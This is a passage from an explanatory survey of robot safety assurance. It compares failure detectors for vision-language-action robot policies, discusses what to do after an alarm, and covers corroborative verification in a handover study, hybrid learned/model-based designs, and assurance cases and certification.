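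Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) note in *RAFAIL* that detectors that flag unfamiliar runs can react to harmless changes in a scene and miss a small error that ruins the task. Their detector examines pairs of things, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and the place where it should go. It gives more weight to the pairs that matter at the current stage of the task, and an alarm shows which pair looks wrong.

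In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) train a second network to break the policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They give a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if that description is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including on new runs. Their failure detector, MIND, bases its alarms on the named features.

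Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) present the simplest detector in *RESCUE*. It measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between two checks. They tested it on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

| Detector | Test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the gripper moved (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 87.9% | 7.3% |
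| Time since the gripper moved | π0.5, simulated | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| MIND (Ahmed and colleagues) | π0.5, simulated | 99% | 3% |
| MIND, best version chosen in advance | π0.5, physical robot, stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 |

The tasks and failures differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors. For RAFAIL, Schneider and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 73.4% over three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative they tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing would give 50%.

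A person can read the whole gripper rule, but it is hardly a model of the robot. It treats a stopped robot as stuck, so it would also trigger when the robot was right to wait. MIND and RAFAIL attach readable labels to a learned score. These labels may help an engineer investigate an alarm, but they don't predict what the robot will do next.

The labels can also mislead. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction to stay strongly active, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. An engineer relying on the feature's name would have expected the share to rise. A language model that wrote explanations from MIND's records identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases with one policy, and in 3 of 8 cases on the physical robot.

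### What to do after an alarm

Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect weak brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. If the warehouse robot's brakes deliver only 1 m/s², it can start braking 2.41 m from the wall, or it can keep the 1.68 m limit and slow down to about 1.6 m/s. Either change is enough if the cause is a puddle. If the brakes are wearing out, both figures may soon be wrong, and the alarm alone doesn't reveal the cause.

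Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how much the response matters. They saved the state of simulated runs at regular intervals, then restarted from each saved state many times with different responses. Of 66 failed runs with OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a point from which simply continuing would probably succeed. When the robot could also pause, let go of anything it was holding and back away before trying again, 34 did. With a deliberately weakened policy, the same recovery routine made things worse.

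They also calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, if every alarm stops the attempt and resets the scene. About 137 in 1,000 attempts failed. Each failure wasted 0.23 times as long as a reset takes, so a detector that stopped every failure immediately would save the time of about 31 resets. A false alarm wastes the time of about 1.3 resets, including the replacement attempt. Such a detector would therefore save time only if it raised fewer than about 24 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 2.8%. The gripper rule catches fewer failures, and later, so its limit is only 1%, but it actually raised false alarms in 7.3% of successful attempts.

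On the two main sets of tests, none of the monitors clearly did better than never intervening. But in every failure the robot ran out of time, and the calculation doesn't count damage or injury. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping early prevented it, a false-alarm rate of about 13% would be acceptable by the same calculation for a detector that caught every failure. Far more false alarms could be justified for a robot working near people than for one stacking cups alone.

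Detection scores can also overstate how well a monitor works. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end.

### Checking a proof against simulation and trials

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used model checking, simulation and physical trials to verify a robot that hands objects to people. They call this corroborative verification. When the methods disagree, engineers look for the reason and correct whatever is wrong.

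The robot was supposed to complete at least 95% of handovers. At first, the model checker gave a success rate of almost 100%, the simulator gave 80%, and in trials with ten people the robot succeeded 88 times out of 100.

In the simulator, the robot sometimes dropped the object, which the formal model didn't allow for. The real robot dropped it much less often, but its sensors sometimes failed to register that a person was gripping the object. When the team added the measured sensor failure rates to the formal model, the calculated success rate stayed close to 100%, because the model let the robot keep reading its sensors until they gave a correct reading, while the measured rates applied to a whole handover. Correcting this lowered the success rate to 90%, and adding dropped objects and a rare software crash lowered it to 88%.

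The final success rates from the proof, the simulation and the trials were 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. Webster and colleagues report the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this greatly overstates the precision. If the trials are independent, 88 successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. The team had also adjusted the model and the simulator to match the trials, so the final agreement adds little evidence about the success rate. The original disagreement was more valuable, because it revealed that the first proof had supported a false conclusion.

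### When the methods share an assumption

The handover study also required that the robot not release the object when the person isn't ready. The model checker found that this always holds, and the simulated robot passed all 53 relevant tests. The person was ready every time in the physical trials, so they did not test this requirement.

Both favourable results assume that the sensors never wrongly report a person as ready. The formal model gave this error zero probability because it hadn't happened in the trials, but it couldn't have happened there, since everyone was ready. In the simulation, the check defined "ready" as whatever the sensors reported. Neither method could therefore detect the error. A few trials in which people deliberately held the object badly or looked away would have been more useful than another thousand simulated runs.

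Checking a robot with several methods helps much less if the methods share a false assumption. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe robot. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass it once in 1,000 times. If half of each method's 10% instead comes from one false assumption that they all make, all three will pass it about 5% of the time, 50 times as often. Adding a fourth method that makes the same assumption can't bring this below 5%.

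Agreement between methods is therefore strongest as evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. A policy's score in the simulator it was trained in adds little support to a proof that assumes the same braking rate as the simulator. Stopping the physical robot on a wet floor tests whether that rate is correct.

Fisher (2021) warns in the slides *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that all probabilistic models of real surroundings are wrong, often badly, and that nobody knows by how much. Even small errors in such a model can have huge effects when the controller is trained by deep reinforcement learning, so Fisher considers evidence from these models weak. Fisher, who also worked on the handover study, recommends combining different methods and objects to the popular idea of letting a system act without restriction while a monitor looks for bad behaviour.

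The warning applies most to probabilities, such as how often people step into an aisle. It applies less to a proof that holds for any braking rate from 1.5 to 2 m/s², because the proof needs no probabilities and a monitor can check that the rate stays in that range. But that monitor would not detect other problems, such as a hole in the floor.

### Hybrid designs

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that robots should combine learned parts with parts built from explicit models. They think traditional engineering can't handle the complexity of a robot's surroundings, while end-to-end learned systems are too hard to explain and validate. A car built this way might use a neural network to recognise objects and a model-based program to decide how to respond.

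Engineers could then prove that the decision-making program is correct if the learned parts work. Sifakis and Harel call this relative verification. They admit that somebody must first define "work" for a learned part, probably as a statement about how often it is right. The perception contracts for the taxiing aircraft give one definition by specifying which errors in the network's estimates are harmless.

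Their proposal goes against the trend in much of current robotics. Vision-language-action models use one network to both recognise objects and choose movements, so there may be no separate decision-making program to verify. Engineers can still add a trusted monitor and a fallback outside the network, much as in the Simplex architecture, and Sifakis and Harel also recommend this.

Sifakis and Harel think only simulation and testing can assess an entire autonomous system, but they don't accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety. Some simulated miles test far more than others, and developers would have to show how simulated miles relate to real ones.

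### Assurance cases and certification

Engineers can combine this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it won't hit a wall. Supporting claims would cover the proof, the braking tests, the accuracy of the distance sensor and the program that overrides the network. A good case states the assumptions behind each claim, so a reviewer can see whether two pieces of evidence rely on the same assumption.

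*Verification of the learned model*, guidance on learned components from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence covering every defined operating scenario. Engineers may obtain this evidence by testing or by analysing the network, but they must keep test data separate from training data. According to the guidance, the assumptions about the surroundings that make a model usable are hard to check.

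Certification is a decision by an independent body that a system complies with the relevant rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. A certified machine can still cause harm. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. They add that certification often assumes a fixed list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance, which may not be true for a robot in changing surroundings.

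In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is typically one per billion flight hours, which is even harder to test directly than one accident per million hours. An assurance case therefore has to rely on arguments about how the system works as well as on its operating record.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggest that a robot could carry a description of its parts and another of its safety limits, and use them to check whether it is still within the limits of its certification. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can infer a fault and warn its operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect.

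Leahy and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the dynamic assurance case, which engineers or the robot can update during operation. Suppose the warehouse robot measures a deceleration of 1 m/s², below the range in its model. The software could find the claims that depend on that range, withdraw them and alert the staff. Whenever the company retrains the network, the software could do the same for claims based on tests of the old version.

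Leahy and colleagues also consider a robot that repairs its own assurance case by running new simulations or tests. Engineers would then have to verify the software that decides whether the robot has passed.
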